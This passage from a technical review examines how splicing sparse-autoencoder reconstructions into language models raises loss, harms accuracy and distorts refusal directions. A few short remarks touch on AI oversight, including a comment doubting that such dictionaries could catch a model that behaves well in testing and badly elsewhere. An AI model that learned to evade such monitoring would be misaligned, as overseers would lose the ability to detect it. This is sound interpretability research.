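The error term ε is the reconstruction error e with its sign reversed. If the experimenter computes ε on the clean run and adds it to the reconstruction, the model receives exactly x, and the loss increase is zero at any number of sites. Each error term is then a component of the circuit alongside the latents. The experimenter can remove it or measure its influence on the output, but it has no interpretation.

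The local replacement model of Ameisen and colleagues applies the same idea to a whole stack, one prompt at a time. It keeps the transcoder's latents, adds an error term to the MLP output at every layer and token, and fixes the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors at their values from the original run. Its activations and outputs therefore match the original's exactly on that prompt, however poor the transcoder is, so the match is no evidence that the latents explain anything.

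A separate metric, the replacement score, measures the share of influence on the output that traces back through latents to the words of the prompt. The rest starts at error terms. On one example prompt, the score was 0.61 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for a set of single-layer transcoders. So even with the better dictionary, 39% of the influence came from error terms, which nobody can interpret.

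Error terms cause a further problem when an experimenter changes a latent. The change alters the activations at later layers, so the reconstruction errors there should change too. An experimenter who keeps the old errors assumes they don't. Li tested this assumption on SAEs at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, using sentences where the verb has to agree with its subject. He set a layer 3 latent to zero, predicted the new layer 4 latent values in two ways, and ran the rest of the model with those values and the old error term.

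Predicting the latents more accurately made the output prediction worse, with an average error of 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for the cruder prediction and 0.237 for assuming no effect. The latents that switched on or off at layer 4 changed the reconstruction by more than the activation itself changed. In the real model, a change in the error term cancels the excess.

The effect is worse over two layer-to-layer steps. When Li predicted the change in latents at a third layer through the decoded latents at the middle layer, the error was 88% to 100% of the size of the true change. The error was only 5% when the prediction stayed in the residual stream throughout. These results come from small models and TopK SAEs, whose latents switch on and off abruptly.

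### What the combined loss means for an explanation

A large combined loss means that the latents alone can't compute the answer from the prompt. A particular claim, such as that one latent activates another, may still be true, and researchers can test it in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues did this by switching off latents and comparing the effects on later latents with the influence their graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72.

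Longer chains are less reliable. The same change made in the local replacement model and in the original had similar effects one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The effects differed considerably more over further layers, and their sizes in the replacement model could be badly wrong. An explanation with ten steps therefore needs checks at intermediate steps, even if the first and last agree with an experiment.

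A small combined loss can also be misleading, both because of the compensation that Bushnaq and colleagues found and because a cross-layer transcoder can skip steps in the model's computation. In *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) built a small network that computes logical functions in several steps. The transcoder reproduced the network's behaviour as a sum of one-step computations, which common sparsity penalties can favour because it needs fewer active latents. The paper also reports preliminary signs of this in real language models.

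Replacing only some of a model's layers can reveal whether the replacements compensate for one another. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) tests this with sparse modules that imitate the MLPs of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, replacing the first k layers, the last k layers or a single layer and keeping the rest of the original model. The KL divergence fell steadily as more original layers were kept, which suggests that the modules approximated their own layers and did not rely on one another. Without one term of the training objective, the internal activations still matched closely, but the KL divergence under partial replacement was much higher. Close reconstruction at every layer therefore did not ensure that the modules worked well alongside the original layers.

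The combined loss is also an average over text, so it can be low even when error terms dominate on prompts that matter for safety. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals, Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from, because almost every node on the scrambled tokens was an error term.

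## Which tokens and contexts carry the loss

An average loss increase of 0.08 nats can come from slight harm at every token or from a few ruined predictions. Suppose a splice causes a KL divergence of 0.02 nats at 98% of tokens and 3 nats at the other 2%. The mean is

0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 3 = 0.0796 nats

and the 2% supply three quarters of it. At those tokens, if the text follows the original model's probabilities, the geometric mean probability of the correct token falls to a twentieth of what it was. A second dictionary that costs 0.08 nats at every token gets the same score without ever doing anything as bad.

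The two dictionaries need different repairs. Halving the harm at the ordinary tokens would lower the first dictionary's mean by only 12%, while bringing the bad tokens into line with the rest would lower it by 75%. The first dictionary's score is also noisier. Its KL divergence has a standard deviation of 0.42 nats across tokens, so a test on 5,000 tokens has a standard error of about 0.006, or 7% of the mean. (KL divergence suits this kind of accounting better than the cross-entropy increase, which is negative at some tokens and so doesn't divide into shares.)

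Attention can spread an error at the first token across the whole text, so a histogram of KL divergence by token could look like the second dictionary's even if a single bad reconstruction caused all of the damage. To find out which token's error causes the damage, an experimenter has to replace the activation at one token with its reconstruction and measure how the predictions after it change.

### Token by token in GPT-2 small

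Gurnee compared reconstructions with random errors of equal length. The whole histogram shifted, so the extra harm from reconstructions did not come from just a few ruined predictions, though it could still have come from a few badly reconstructed tokens. Reconstructions also did extra harm when he spliced them in at token 32 alone, which shows that an ordinary token in the middle of a text can cause it too. The gap between the reconstruction and the random error persisted over the next 16 tokens, and its size there depended on how early in the network the splice was.

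Small effects on later tokens can add up. If one splice caused a KL divergence of 0.10 nats at its own token and 0.01 at each of the next 16, the later tokens would account for 62% of the total.

In Gurnee's test against 500 random points, many reconstructions did about as much damage as the average random point, and many did far more. Under the quadratic approximation, the KL divergence from random errors of a fixed length has a standard deviation of about √(2/P) times its mean, where P is the participation ratio of the sensitivity matrix G. Wang and colleagues' values of P for GPT-2 small range from about 6 to 34, which gives a standard deviation of 58% to 24% of the mean. A reconstruction three times as harmful as the average random point would therefore be roughly 3.5 to 8 standard deviations above the mean, which is hard to explain by chance. Gurnee plotted individual tokens, so his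 test doesn't show what share of all tokens have reconstructions this harmful.

He then looked for predictors of a large gap. Position in the text was somewhat related to it, and so was the cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the original, as one would expect, since larger errors can do more extra harm. The number of active latents correlated weakly with the gap, probably because it also correlates with cosine similarity. By far the best predictor was the gap at the same token in other layers.

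Gurnee took this to mean that some tokens are consistently harder for SAEs to represent faithfully. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so a feature that the layer 5 SAE misses is probably also present at layer 6, where the SAE may miss it too. Another possible explanation is that the model is more sensitive to all errors at some tokens. If the gap is a plain difference in nats, a token where the model is twice as sensitive will have twice the gap at every layer, even if the SAE's errors there are no worse than usual. Dividing by the random point's KL divergence would remove this effect.

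### Rare tokens

Gurnee also listed the 20 tokens with the largest average gap at layer 6, among those that occurred at least five times. He saw no obvious pattern, and the gap varied widely between occurrences of the same token, which suggests that the surrounding text matters more than the token itself. The listed tokens looked rare, and a commenter wondered whether the model knew little about them.

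Gurnee thought this was mostly an illusion. An average over five occurrences is much less stable than one over 5,000, so rare tokens will fill both ends of a ranking by average gap even if frequency has no effect. For example, if the gap has a standard deviation of 1 across occurrences, the averages will have a standard deviation of about 0.45 for tokens seen five times and 0.014 for tokens seen 5,000 times. Over all tokens, the correlation between frequency and the gap was about zero.

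Dooms and Wilhelm, using the same set of SAEs, seem to contradict this. They gave GPT-2 small a start marker followed by a single token and measured the squared error of the reconstruction at layers 5, 8 and 11. The more common the token was in web text, the smaller the error. They attribute this to the training data, in which some short sequences of tokens occur millions of times more often than others. An SAE can reduce its average squared error by memorising the common ones, and they estimate that 35% to 45% of this SAE's latents mostly reconstruct common single tokens.

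The two findings are compatible, because the gap is measured between errors of equal length. If a rare token has a longer reconstruction error, Gurnee's random point for that token is equally far away, so the gap need not grow. Frequency may well predict the loss increase itself, even though it doesn't predict how much worse the SAE is than noise. The effect was also weaker for pairs of tokens than for single ones, and most tokens in running text have many others before them.

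### Massive activations

In many models, a few entries of the activation vector take enormous values at a few tokens, largely regardless of the text. MLPs in early layers produce these massive activations, most often at the first position, where they give the vector a large norm.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied how massive activations affect SAEs at the middle layer of ten models. By its cutoffs, 1.4% of tokens had activations with unusually large norms in GPT-2 small, 1.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.9% in Pythia-1.4B. The texts were Wikipedia paragraphs averaging about 70 tokens, so there was roughly one such token per paragraph in GPT-2 small and two in Pythia-1.4B.

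Most of the variance can lie along the first principal component, and in some models this is mainly due to the first token position. Masking that position cut the component's share of the variance from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. The share fell only from 96% to 92% in Pythia-1.4B and stayed above 99% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The drop in Llama also depended on the start marker. Without one, the component still had 91% of the variance after the first position was masked.

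One of their experiments is close to the invented example with 2% of bad tokens. They trained SAEs on activations after removing those with a norm more than ten times the median, then spliced the SAEs in at every token. The loss was higher than with SAEs trained on all activations, by 1.21 nats in GPT-2, 0.73 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.36 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.31 in Pythia-1.4B. On tokens below the cutoff, the filtered SAEs reconstructed the activations slightly better than the standard ones in every model except Qwen. So in GPT-2, more than a nat of extra loss came from about one token in 70, of a kind excluded from the SAE's training.

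Qwen-Scope, a released set of SAEs, was trained without activations that have extreme norms. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, two of these SAEs had FVUs of 1.02 and 1.10 over all tokens, which is worse than always predicting the mean activation. When Delisle and Tan removed 0.8% of the tokens, the FVUs fell to 0.24 and 0.21. They didn't measure the loss for these SAEs, but a fair splice would have to keep the original activations at the removed tokens.

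### Nine models, with and without the leading component

SAEs trained on every token do reconstruct massive activations, but this leaves few latents for the rest of the activation. Delisle and Tan found that at tokens with activations of unusually large norm, a standard TopK SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with the leading component.

So that the SAE would not have to reconstruct the leading component, they subtracted it from each activation, trained a new SAE on the remainder, and added the exact component back to the reconstruction before splicing it in. The table gives the cross-entropy increase in nats for both kinds of SAE.

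| Model | Variance on the leading component | Untouched loss | Increase, standard SAE | Increase, component restored | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 96.9% | 3.958 | 0.081 | 0.074 | 8.3% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 4.540 | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 3.953 | 0.159 | 0.147 | 7.8% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 3.190 | 0.108 | 0.097 | 10.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 2.967 | 0.238 | 0.213 | 10.6% |
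| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 2.725 | 0.089 | 0.086 | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 2.510 | 0.115 | 0.065 | 43.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 3.107 | 0.089 | 0.084 | 4.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 2.884 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 2.8% |

The increases depend on the SAEs as well as the models. Each SAE has only four latents per activation dimension and was trained on a sample of 5 million tokens, compared with billions for the large released suites. The table's results also come from a single training seed and about 18,000 predictions per model.

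Llama and Qwen both have nearly all their variance on the leading component, but restoring it helps Qwen far more. Another of Delisle and Tan's experiments suggests why. They replaced the leading component at each token with its average value at that position in the text, without using an SAE. Llama's loss didn't change, while Qwen's rose from 2.58 to 4.44 nats. So in Llama the component carries almost no information beyond the token's position, mainly whether it is the start marker, and an SAE can store that as one fixed pattern. In Qwen the component depends on the text, so the SAE has to reconstruct it accurately at each token.

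Qwen's ordinary tokens are also affected. The standard SAE used about 27 of its 64 latents there on directions aligned with the leading component, compared with three in GPT-2 and one in Pythia-1.4B. Restoring the component lowered the squared error outside it by 15% at ordinary tokens and by 88% at the 1.9% of tokens with unusually long activations, which had accounted for about a quarter of that error. Delisle and Tan don't divide the loss increase between these two groups, so it is unclear how much of Qwen's 0.05-nat gain comes from each.

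Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) does not show which tokens and contexts carry the loss. The standard Qwen SAE explains 99.96% of the variance overall but misses 33% of the variance outside the leading component. The overall figure is high because most of the variance comes from a few tokens that the SAE reconstructs well along one direction.

The smaller reductions are less certain than they look in the table. In a second comparison, with three seeds and 64 texts, GPT-2's spliced loss was 4.114 nats with and without the restored component, so its 8% gain disappeared. Restoring the component lowered Qwen's loss from 2.505 to 2.462. The component adds one number per token, but that doesn't explain Qwen's gain, because an SAE with 63 latents plus the component reached 2.465. In Pythia-1.4B, the benefit shrank with depth, from 0.011 nats at layer 3 to 0.006 at layer 12 and 0.002 at layer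 23, where the leading component accounts for only 11% of the variance.

### The start of a text and long contexts

Apart from the very first token, the early tokens of a text are easy for an SAE to reconstruct. In Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error rises from near zero over the first few tokens, which makes sense because an activation with little text before it has little to represent. The loss increase was also slightly lower at these tokens, though noisy across positions. Because early tokens are easier to reconstruct, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) leaves out the first 200 tokens of every 1,024-token text.

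In the Gemma 2 results, the loss increase does not obviously grow along a text over 1,024 tokens, even though a full splice gives later tokens more faulty activations to attend to. The errors of earlier tokens may partly cancel, each prediction may depend on only a few earlier tokens, or the effect may be too small to see in such noisy data.

Text length changes the squared-error figures a lot. Delisle and Tan evaluated a released SAE for layer 6 of Pythia-160M on texts of 128 and 2,049 tokens. The FVU rose fivefold, from 0.024 to 0.119, because longer texts have fewer tokens with massive activations per thousand tokens, so these tokens inflate the total variance less. The error outside the leading component fell slightly, from 0.194 to 0.178 of the variance there, so the rise in FVU doesn't show that long texts are much harder to reconstruct. The longer texts were also separate articles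 joined end to end rather than single long documents.

The loss increase may depend on text length in a similar way, but for a different reason. A start marker is one of 70 tokens in a short paragraph and one of 2,000 in a long text, but if it is badly reconstructed, it can affect every prediction in either through attention. Lengthening the text therefore reduces the marker's share of the squared error much more than its share of the loss increase.

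None of these experiments uses texts longer than about 2,000 tokens. Gurnee used 128, and the nine-model table is based on paragraphs of at most 128. Current models can process texts hundreds of times longer, and the loss increase from a splice at that length is unknown.

### Text unlike the dictionary's training data

An SAE can only learn directions for what occurs in its training text, so its errors should grow on other kinds of text. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) measured this increase in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. They trained two SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a small chat model, using the Pile (mostly documents and web text) for one and a large collection of conversations between people and chatbots for the other. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings. They then spliced each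 SAE into the model and tested it on both kinds of text.

| Text | SAE's training text | L0 | Variance explained | Loss increase (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 0.390 | 96.2% |
| Chat | Pile | 75 | 75.4% | 0.502 | 95.1% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 0.280 | 97.1% |
| Pile | Chat | 71 | 74.2% | 0.616 | 93.7% |

Training the SAE on mismatched data made the loss increase 29% larger on chat text and more than twice as large on the Pile. In both cases the mismatched SAE also used more latents per token, so the difference would have been larger at equal L0. The effect may be larger on the Pile because the Pile covers a wider range of subjects than conversations do, so an SAE trained on conversations misses more.

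Variance explained fell by 6 points on chat text and 7 on the Pile, but the extra loss was 0.11 nats on chat text and 0.34 on the Pile. The directions missing from the chat-trained SAE evidently matter more for predictions on the Pile than the directions missing from the Pile-trained SAE do for predictions on chat text.

The loss increase also depends on the model. Kissane and colleagues trained another SAE on the base version of the model, before chat training, using the same conversations. It explained 80.1% of the variance, slightly less than the chat model's SAE, and had a slightly lower L0, but the loss increase was only 0.159 nats. Splicing a similarly accurate reconstruction into the chat model increased the loss about two and a half times as much on the same kind of text. In He, Shu and colleagues' test on Llama-3.1-8B, the loss increased less in the instruction-tuned version, but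 they changed the text and the model together, so the two results don't strictly conflict.

The figures come from 20 texts of 2,048 tokens and one SAE per condition, of an L1 type that newer designs have surpassed. The doubling on the Pile is probably reliable, but the 29% figure is less so.

Average loss can hide a serious gap even when it is measured on the right kind of text. Kissane and colleagues studied the refusal direction, the difference between the model's average activation on harmful requests and on harmless ones. The Pile-trained SAE needed more than 32 latents to reproduce this direction as well as a single latent from the chat-trained SAE did. They suspect that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for an SAE of this size to learn a dedicated latent for them. A difference of 0.11 nats in average loss gives little indication of this gap, because few tokens in an ordinary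 conversation depend on whether the model is about to refuse.

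## What a model can still do when it runs on reconstructions

A splice that barely raises a language model's average loss may still take away a particular skill, such as answering questions about a long story. Testing the spliced model on the task would check this directly, but researchers have run such tests much less often than they have measured loss. Many of the accuracy figures they publish come from models whose latents they had also edited.

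### When one token decides the answer

A reading-comprehension question may be 500 tokens long but scored on only one of them, the answer. If a splice cuts the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss at that token rises by 2.2 nats, which adds only 0.004 to the average over the 500 tokens. On a test made up of such questions, the model would go from getting most answers right to getting most wrong, with almost no change in its average loss.

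Accuracy also depends on which answer ranks first, whatever the margin. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 and a wrong one 0.45. A splice that swaps these probabilities makes the answer wrong, although the KL divergence is only 0.02 nats. Another splice might lower the right answer from 0.99 to 0.6, which raises the loss at that token by 0.5 nats but leaves the answer unchanged. Accuracy on easy questions can therefore stay high despite a lot of damage. On borderline questions, answers flip in both directions, so the score may stay the same even when many answers change. Counting the questions on which the original and spliced models disagree would reveal these changes.

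### When the model writes its own text

When loss is measured, the model reads existing text, so a bad prediction for one token doesn't change the text it uses to predict the next. When the model generates an answer, each token it picks is added to the text it reads, so a mistake stays there for later predictions.

For whole answers the KL divergence is a sum. Let P and Q be the probabilities that the original and the spliced model give to complete answers of n tokens. Then

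KL(P, Q) = Σₜ E[ KL(pₜ, qₜ) ], summed over t = 1 to n

where the expectation E is over texts that the original model writes. A divergence of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 200 tokens, so the spliced model gives the original's typical answer a probability about 22,000 times smaller. Much of that can be harmless, because there are many good ways to word an answer.

A cruder calculation shows how the harmful part might grow with answer length. Suppose the splice changes the model's top choice at 1% of tokens, and one change in 20 ruins the answer. About 10% of 200-token answers would then fail, and 63% of 2,000-token answers. The calculation assumes that the model never recovers from a mistake, but some models do correct themselves. It also assumes a constant rate of mistakes, but the rate could rise, because text that has gone wrong may be unlike the dictionary's training data,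 which would make the reconstructions worse. Loss on a fixed text can't show which of these effects is larger.

In an online discussion of SAE quality, one participant suggested that people who train dictionaries spend some time talking to the spliced model to see what it does worse.

### GPT-2 small on two reading tests

Anders and Bloom (2024), in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, gave GPT-2 small two reading tests while replacing the residual stream at one layer with its reconstruction. They used SAEs that Bloom had trained on 128-token passages of web text. Gurnee tested the same SAEs against random errors a month later.

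In the first test, LAMBADA, the model has to supply the last word of a short passage of fiction. The unmodified model got 26.6% of 1,000 passages right. Splicing in reconstructions reduced accuracy only a little at early layers and appreciably more at late layers. Anders and Bloom plot the drops but don't give figures.

The average loss was only a rough guide to these scores. It was about the same for splices at layers 10 and 11, but accuracy was lower at layer 11. The loss on LAMBADA was also lower at layer 4 than at layer 3, whereas Bloom had found that the loss on web text rose with every layer up to layer 10.

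The second test was the Children's Book Test, in which the model reads 20 sentences of a story and then fills in a missing noun in the next one. The untouched model scored 41.9%, and the pattern across layers was the reverse of the first test's. Splicing in reconstructions at early layers reduced accuracy to about 0%, while splicing them in at later layers reduced it to roughly 28%, about two thirds of the original score.

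The reversal probably occurred because the stories are long compared with the 128-token passages on which Bloom trained the SAEs. When Anders and Bloom ran the SAEs on web passages of 1,024 tokens, the squared error, the total latent activation and the loss increase stayed reasonable up to about the 128th token and then rose steeply, most of all at layers 1 to 4. The 0% score is therefore strong evidence that these SAEs fail on texts longer than those they were trained on, but weak evidence that they lack whatever the model uses to understand stories.

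A commenter on the post suggested that the error arises because GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, and an SAE trained on 128-token passages was not trained on the vectors for later positions. Another participant thought this accounted for most of the error at layer 0 but doubted that it explained the error at later layers, where activations have about ten times the norm and the position vector is only a small part of them. Most current models encode position inside attention instead of adding such a vector, so they should not have this problem. Their dictionaries still need to be tested at each length beyond that of the training passages.

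Anders and Bloom also looked at individual LAMBADA passages. Squared error and latent activation had roughly the same distribution whether the spliced model answered correctly or not, so neither would have predicted which answers the splice would lose. On a few passages, the splice turned a wrong answer into a right one even though it made the right word less probable, because it lowered the probability of the rival words more.

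The same passage could gain from a splice at one layer and lose from a splice at another, with no strong tendency for particular passages to do worse at every layer. Gurnee found the opposite for single tokens, where the gap at other layers best predicted the gap at a given layer. Gurnee used KL divergence, in which any change to the predictions registers as harm, whereas the first result is based on the probability of one particular word, which can go up or down.

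A commenter found the results encouraging for text like the training data, but also saw them as adding to the evidence that SAEs fail on text even slightly unlike it. He therefore doubted that SAEs would be useful for catching a model that behaves well in testing and badly in unfamiliar situations. Another participant replied that an unfamiliar situation needn't produce unfamiliar activations, so an SAE might still work there. Neither had an experiment to settle the question.

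### Image questions

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) tested a much larger model, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-Next, on harder questions. LLaVA-Next is a language model that also takes images, which a separate network turns into tokens. The researchers trained SAEs on five of its middle layers, using 1.2 million captioned images. Each SAE had about 32,000 latents, with an average of five active per token.

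They then tested the model on three sets of questions about images (MMMU, MMMU-Pro and A-OKVQA). Accuracy fell slightly when they spliced in reconstructions at the image tokens only. When they spliced them in at every token, accuracy dropped to near chance and the model failed to give a coherent response. Yet on held-out captions, the dictionary was fairly competitive with SAEs for text-only models on the usual measure, the fraction of loss recovered against zero ablation.

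Rajaram and colleagues think the cause is probably the difference between their training data, mostly captions with simple instructions, and the more complex test questions. This is plausible, given how much the training text mattered in Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. Another possible cause is that five active latents is very few for a token of text in the middle of a complicated question. An SAE trained on the same captions with 50 or 100 active latents would help separate the two explanations.

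The good result at image tokens is only limited evidence that the latents capture what the model sees. In another experiment, they set the residual stream to zero at all image tokens, one layer at a time. Beyond layer 12, this hardly affected the coherence of the model's descriptions, so they conclude that the model has by then moved the image information into the text tokens. If so, a splice at the image tokens of layers 16, 20 or 24 could lose nearly all the information there without reducing accuracy. A small drop in accuracy at layer 8 would be much better evidence. Coherence is also an imperfect measure, because a model can describe the wrong scene fluently.

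### A base model's dictionary in a chat model

A base model has learned only to continue text, and a chat model is a base model that has been trained further. Many public dictionaries, including the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope suites, are trained on activations from base models, but researchers often apply them to the chat version. This assumes that the two models use nearly the same directions.

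Judged by average loss, an SAE trained on a base model usually transfers well to the chat version. At the middle of Mistral-7B, an SAE trained on the base model raised the chat model's loss by 0.10 nats, compared with 0.08 for an SAE trained on the chat model itself. The base SAE explained less of the variance (61% against 69%) and used more latents per token (126 against 101). Transfer in the other direction was worse. The chat SAE raised the base model's loss by 0.28 nats, compared with 0.12 for the base model's own SAE. These figures exclude activations with extreme norms. These activations make up less than 1% of the total, but an SAE from the other version of the model reconstructs them so badly that the errors spread to other tokens.

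*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) gives a similar comparison for Gemma-2-2B. The same Gemma Scope dictionary raised the loss on web text by 0.863 nats in the base model and 0.886 in the chat model. It transferred well only in the sense that it was about equally inaccurate in both. Both increases are very large, cutting the geometric mean probability of the correct token to about 42% of its original value. Delisle and Tan measured an increase of 0.089 nats in the same base model with their own SAE.

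SAEs for the first-generation Gemma 2B also failed to transfer to its chat version, whose weights are unusually far from the base model's. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a project from an AI safety course, compared a Gemma-2b fine-tuned for coding with a Mistral-7B fine-tuned for mathematics. The SAE did reasonably well on the mathematics model but significantly worse on the coding model. Both failures seem to involve the same base model, so coding may have little to do with the second.

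Some work relies on dictionaries transferring between models that outsiders can't check. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model and used it to encode chat conversations in further-trained versions. Encoding alone leaves the model's activations unchanged, so it doesn't increase the loss. But if further training created a direction that the base model lacked, the dictionary may have no latent for it, and the latent values wouldn't show that it was missing.

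### Whether a chat model still declines harmful requests

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma. The two SAEs gave similar losses in the chat model, but the chat SAE reconstructed the refusal direction more accurately, with a cosine similarity to the original of 0.98, compared with 0.86 for the base SAE. After the best rescaling, the base SAE therefore misses about 26% of that direction's squared length, and the chat SAE about 4%. This agrees with Kissane and colleagues' result on the Pile-trained SAE for Qwen.

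A spliced model may behave the same even when its reconstructions represent a direction poorly, because the part that remains may be enough to trigger a refusal. The direct test is to splice in the reconstructions and read the model's answers. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that splicing at one layer made harmful answers to plainly harmful requests less common in five open models and more common in a sixth.

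Most of the models gave fewer harmful answers when they ran on reconstructions, but this doesn't show that their judgement stayed intact, because a model that has become incoherent also gives fewer harmful answers. The test also doesn't show whether the models began to refuse harmless requests.

Refusals can be hard to count when a model produces nonsense. Yeo and colleagues found that when refusals are detected by set phrases such as "I cannot help", repetitive nonsense is counted as an answer to the request, and that one safety classifier often marked nonsense as unsafe. A classifier that checked whether the text did what the request asked was more accurate. A fair test of a spliced chat model would therefore have to score coherence separately, on both harmless and harmful requests.

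Loss after transfer has been tested fairly widely, but a chat model's behavior after transfer is mostly assumed. The loss figures for Mistral and Gemma don't show whether the spliced model follows a requested format, remembers an earlier instruction or holds a conversation.

### Scores on standard tests after an edit

Published accuracy figures for general knowledge, science and mathematics often come from experiments in which researchers changed some latents and checked that the model still worked. For example, *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) reports seven models' scores on four benchmarks before and after steering with sparse features. MMLU covers 57 academic subjects, ARC-Challenge covers school science, BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a text, and PIQA tests physical common sense. The mean score was 0.74 before and after steering, and no model's score on any benchmark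 changed by more than 0.01.

The relevance of these scores to splices depends on how the experimenter steers the model. If the experimenter rebuilds each activation from the edited latents, the model runs with the reconstruction error, and the unchanged scores would be evidence that the dictionary preserves what the tests measure. If the experimenter instead adds the edit to the original activation, the model never runs on reconstructions, and the scores reflect only the effect of the edit. All four tests are also multiple choice, so mistakes can't accumulate as they can in generated text.

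Yeo and colleagues edited latents connected with refusal in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and measured the side effects on unrelated text and questions. For comparison, they also changed the activations along the refusal direction without using a dictionary. GSM8K is a set of school math problems that require the model to write out an answer.

| Measure | Untouched model | Direct change, no dictionary | Edited latents |
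|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, loss on the Pile (nats) | 2.852 | 2.944 | 2.891 |
| Llama, loss on the Pile (nats) | 1.840 | 1.869 | 1.960 |
| Gemma, GSM8K | 62.2% | 59.8% | 60.1% |
| Llama, GSM8K | 83.7% | 84.4% | 84.2% |
| Gemma, ARC-Challenge | 73.7% | 69.4% | 72.9% |
| Llama, ARC-Challenge | 81.7% | 81.1% | 77.6% |

Editing latents raised Llama's loss by 0.12 nats and lowered its science score by four points, but its mathematics score stayed about the same. This suggests that tasks with long generated answers, such as mathematics, are not always affected most.

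The cause of Llama's higher loss is harder to identify. Yeo and colleagues tried four ways of choosing which latents to edit, and all four raised the loss on the Pile by 0.12 to 0.16 nats, compared with 0.03 for the direct change. Either a splice error common to all four or a general sensitivity of Llama to edits of this size would produce this pattern. The second is closer to their own explanation. Their equation for the activation includes the error term, and if they restored that term in the experiments, the splice can't be responsible.

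### The control that an editing experiment needs

Running the same procedure on Llama with every latent unchanged would test whether the procedure includes the error term. If the loss stayed at 1.840, the error term would be included. If the loss rose by about 0.12, replacing the activations with reconstructions would account for most of the damage attributed to the edits.

In general, let A₀ be the score of the original model, A₁ the score with the unedited reconstruction spliced in, and A₂ the score with the edited one. The usual comparison is

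A₂ − A₀ = (A₂ − A₁) + (A₁ − A₀)

The first bracket is the effect of the edit, and the second is the effect of the splice. If the original model scores 80%, the spliced model 74%, and the spliced model with the edit 73%, the edit lowered accuracy by one point, but a comparison with the original model would attribute all seven points to it. This mistake can also make an edit look more successful than it was. An experimenter who wants to remove knowledge of a subject might see accuracy on that subject fall by seven points and credit the chosen latents, when the splice caused six of those points.

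An experimenter can avoid this by comparing the edited model with the spliced, unedited one, A₁. Lamsiyah and colleagues' solution is to add the reconstruction error back, which makes A₀ the right comparison. During generation, the experimenter has to recompute the error at each new token because the text will have changed. Comparing edits to the chosen latents with edits to an equal number of randomly chosen ones also cancels the splice's effect, as long as both runs handle the error in the same way.

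The two main solutions can give different results. Suppose a feature contributes 5 units along some direction, but the SAE reconstructs only 4 because of shrinkage. Setting the latent to zero in the spliced model removes the feature completely, since the reconstruction already lacks the fifth unit. With the error added back, one unit stays in the activation and may still affect the model's output. Adding the error back can therefore make a feature look less important than it is.

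Editing inside the spliced model has the opposite weakness. If the splice has already destroyed a skill, as it did for GPT-2 small on long stories, no edit can lower the score further, so a latent that the original model depends on will seem to have no effect. Reporting A₀ and A₁ together would let readers see when this has happened, and the extra run takes no more compute than the edited one.

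## Reducing the loss of a dictionary that is already trained

Researchers can lower a trained dictionary's loss increase by fine-tuning the dictionary on the language model's output, adapting the language model to the dictionary, correcting the latent values, or adding a second dictionary for what the first one misses. The two best-tested methods, fine-tuning the dictionary and adapting the model, remove between 20% and 55% of the loss increase with a small fraction of the compute that training takes.

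### End-to-end training

The idea of training a dictionary on the model's output comes from end-to-end SAEs. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, dropped the squared error from the usual objective. At each training step they spliced the SAE's reconstruction into the frozen language model, ran the remaining layers and adjusted the SAE to minimise

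KL + φ Σᵢ fᵢ

where KL is the splice's KL divergence and φ is the weight of the sparsity penalty.

Nothing in this objective requires the reconstruction to resemble the activation. An SAE could send the later layers an unusual vector that they happen to turn into the right prediction by a different route. To discourage this, Braun and colleagues trained a second version with an extra term. For an SAE at layer ℓ of a model with L layers, the term is

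(β / (L − ℓ)) Σₖ ‖ĥₖ − hₖ‖²

summed over the layers k between the SAE and the output. Here hₖ is the original model's activation at layer k and ĥₖ is the spliced model's. They left out the error at the SAE's own layer, so that the SAE could still drop whatever the later layers ignore.

The table compares their results for SAEs with similar L0 values on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. Each entry is the loss increase in nats, with L0 in brackets.

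| Layer | Ordinary SAE | End-to-end SAE | End-to-end SAE with later-layer term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.101 (18.4) | 0.043 (18.6) | 0.039 (17.9) |
| 6 | 0.228 (42.8) | 0.099 (39.7) | 0.124 (36.8) |
| 10 | 0.202 (74.9) | 0.131 (62.3) | 0.144 (70.2) |

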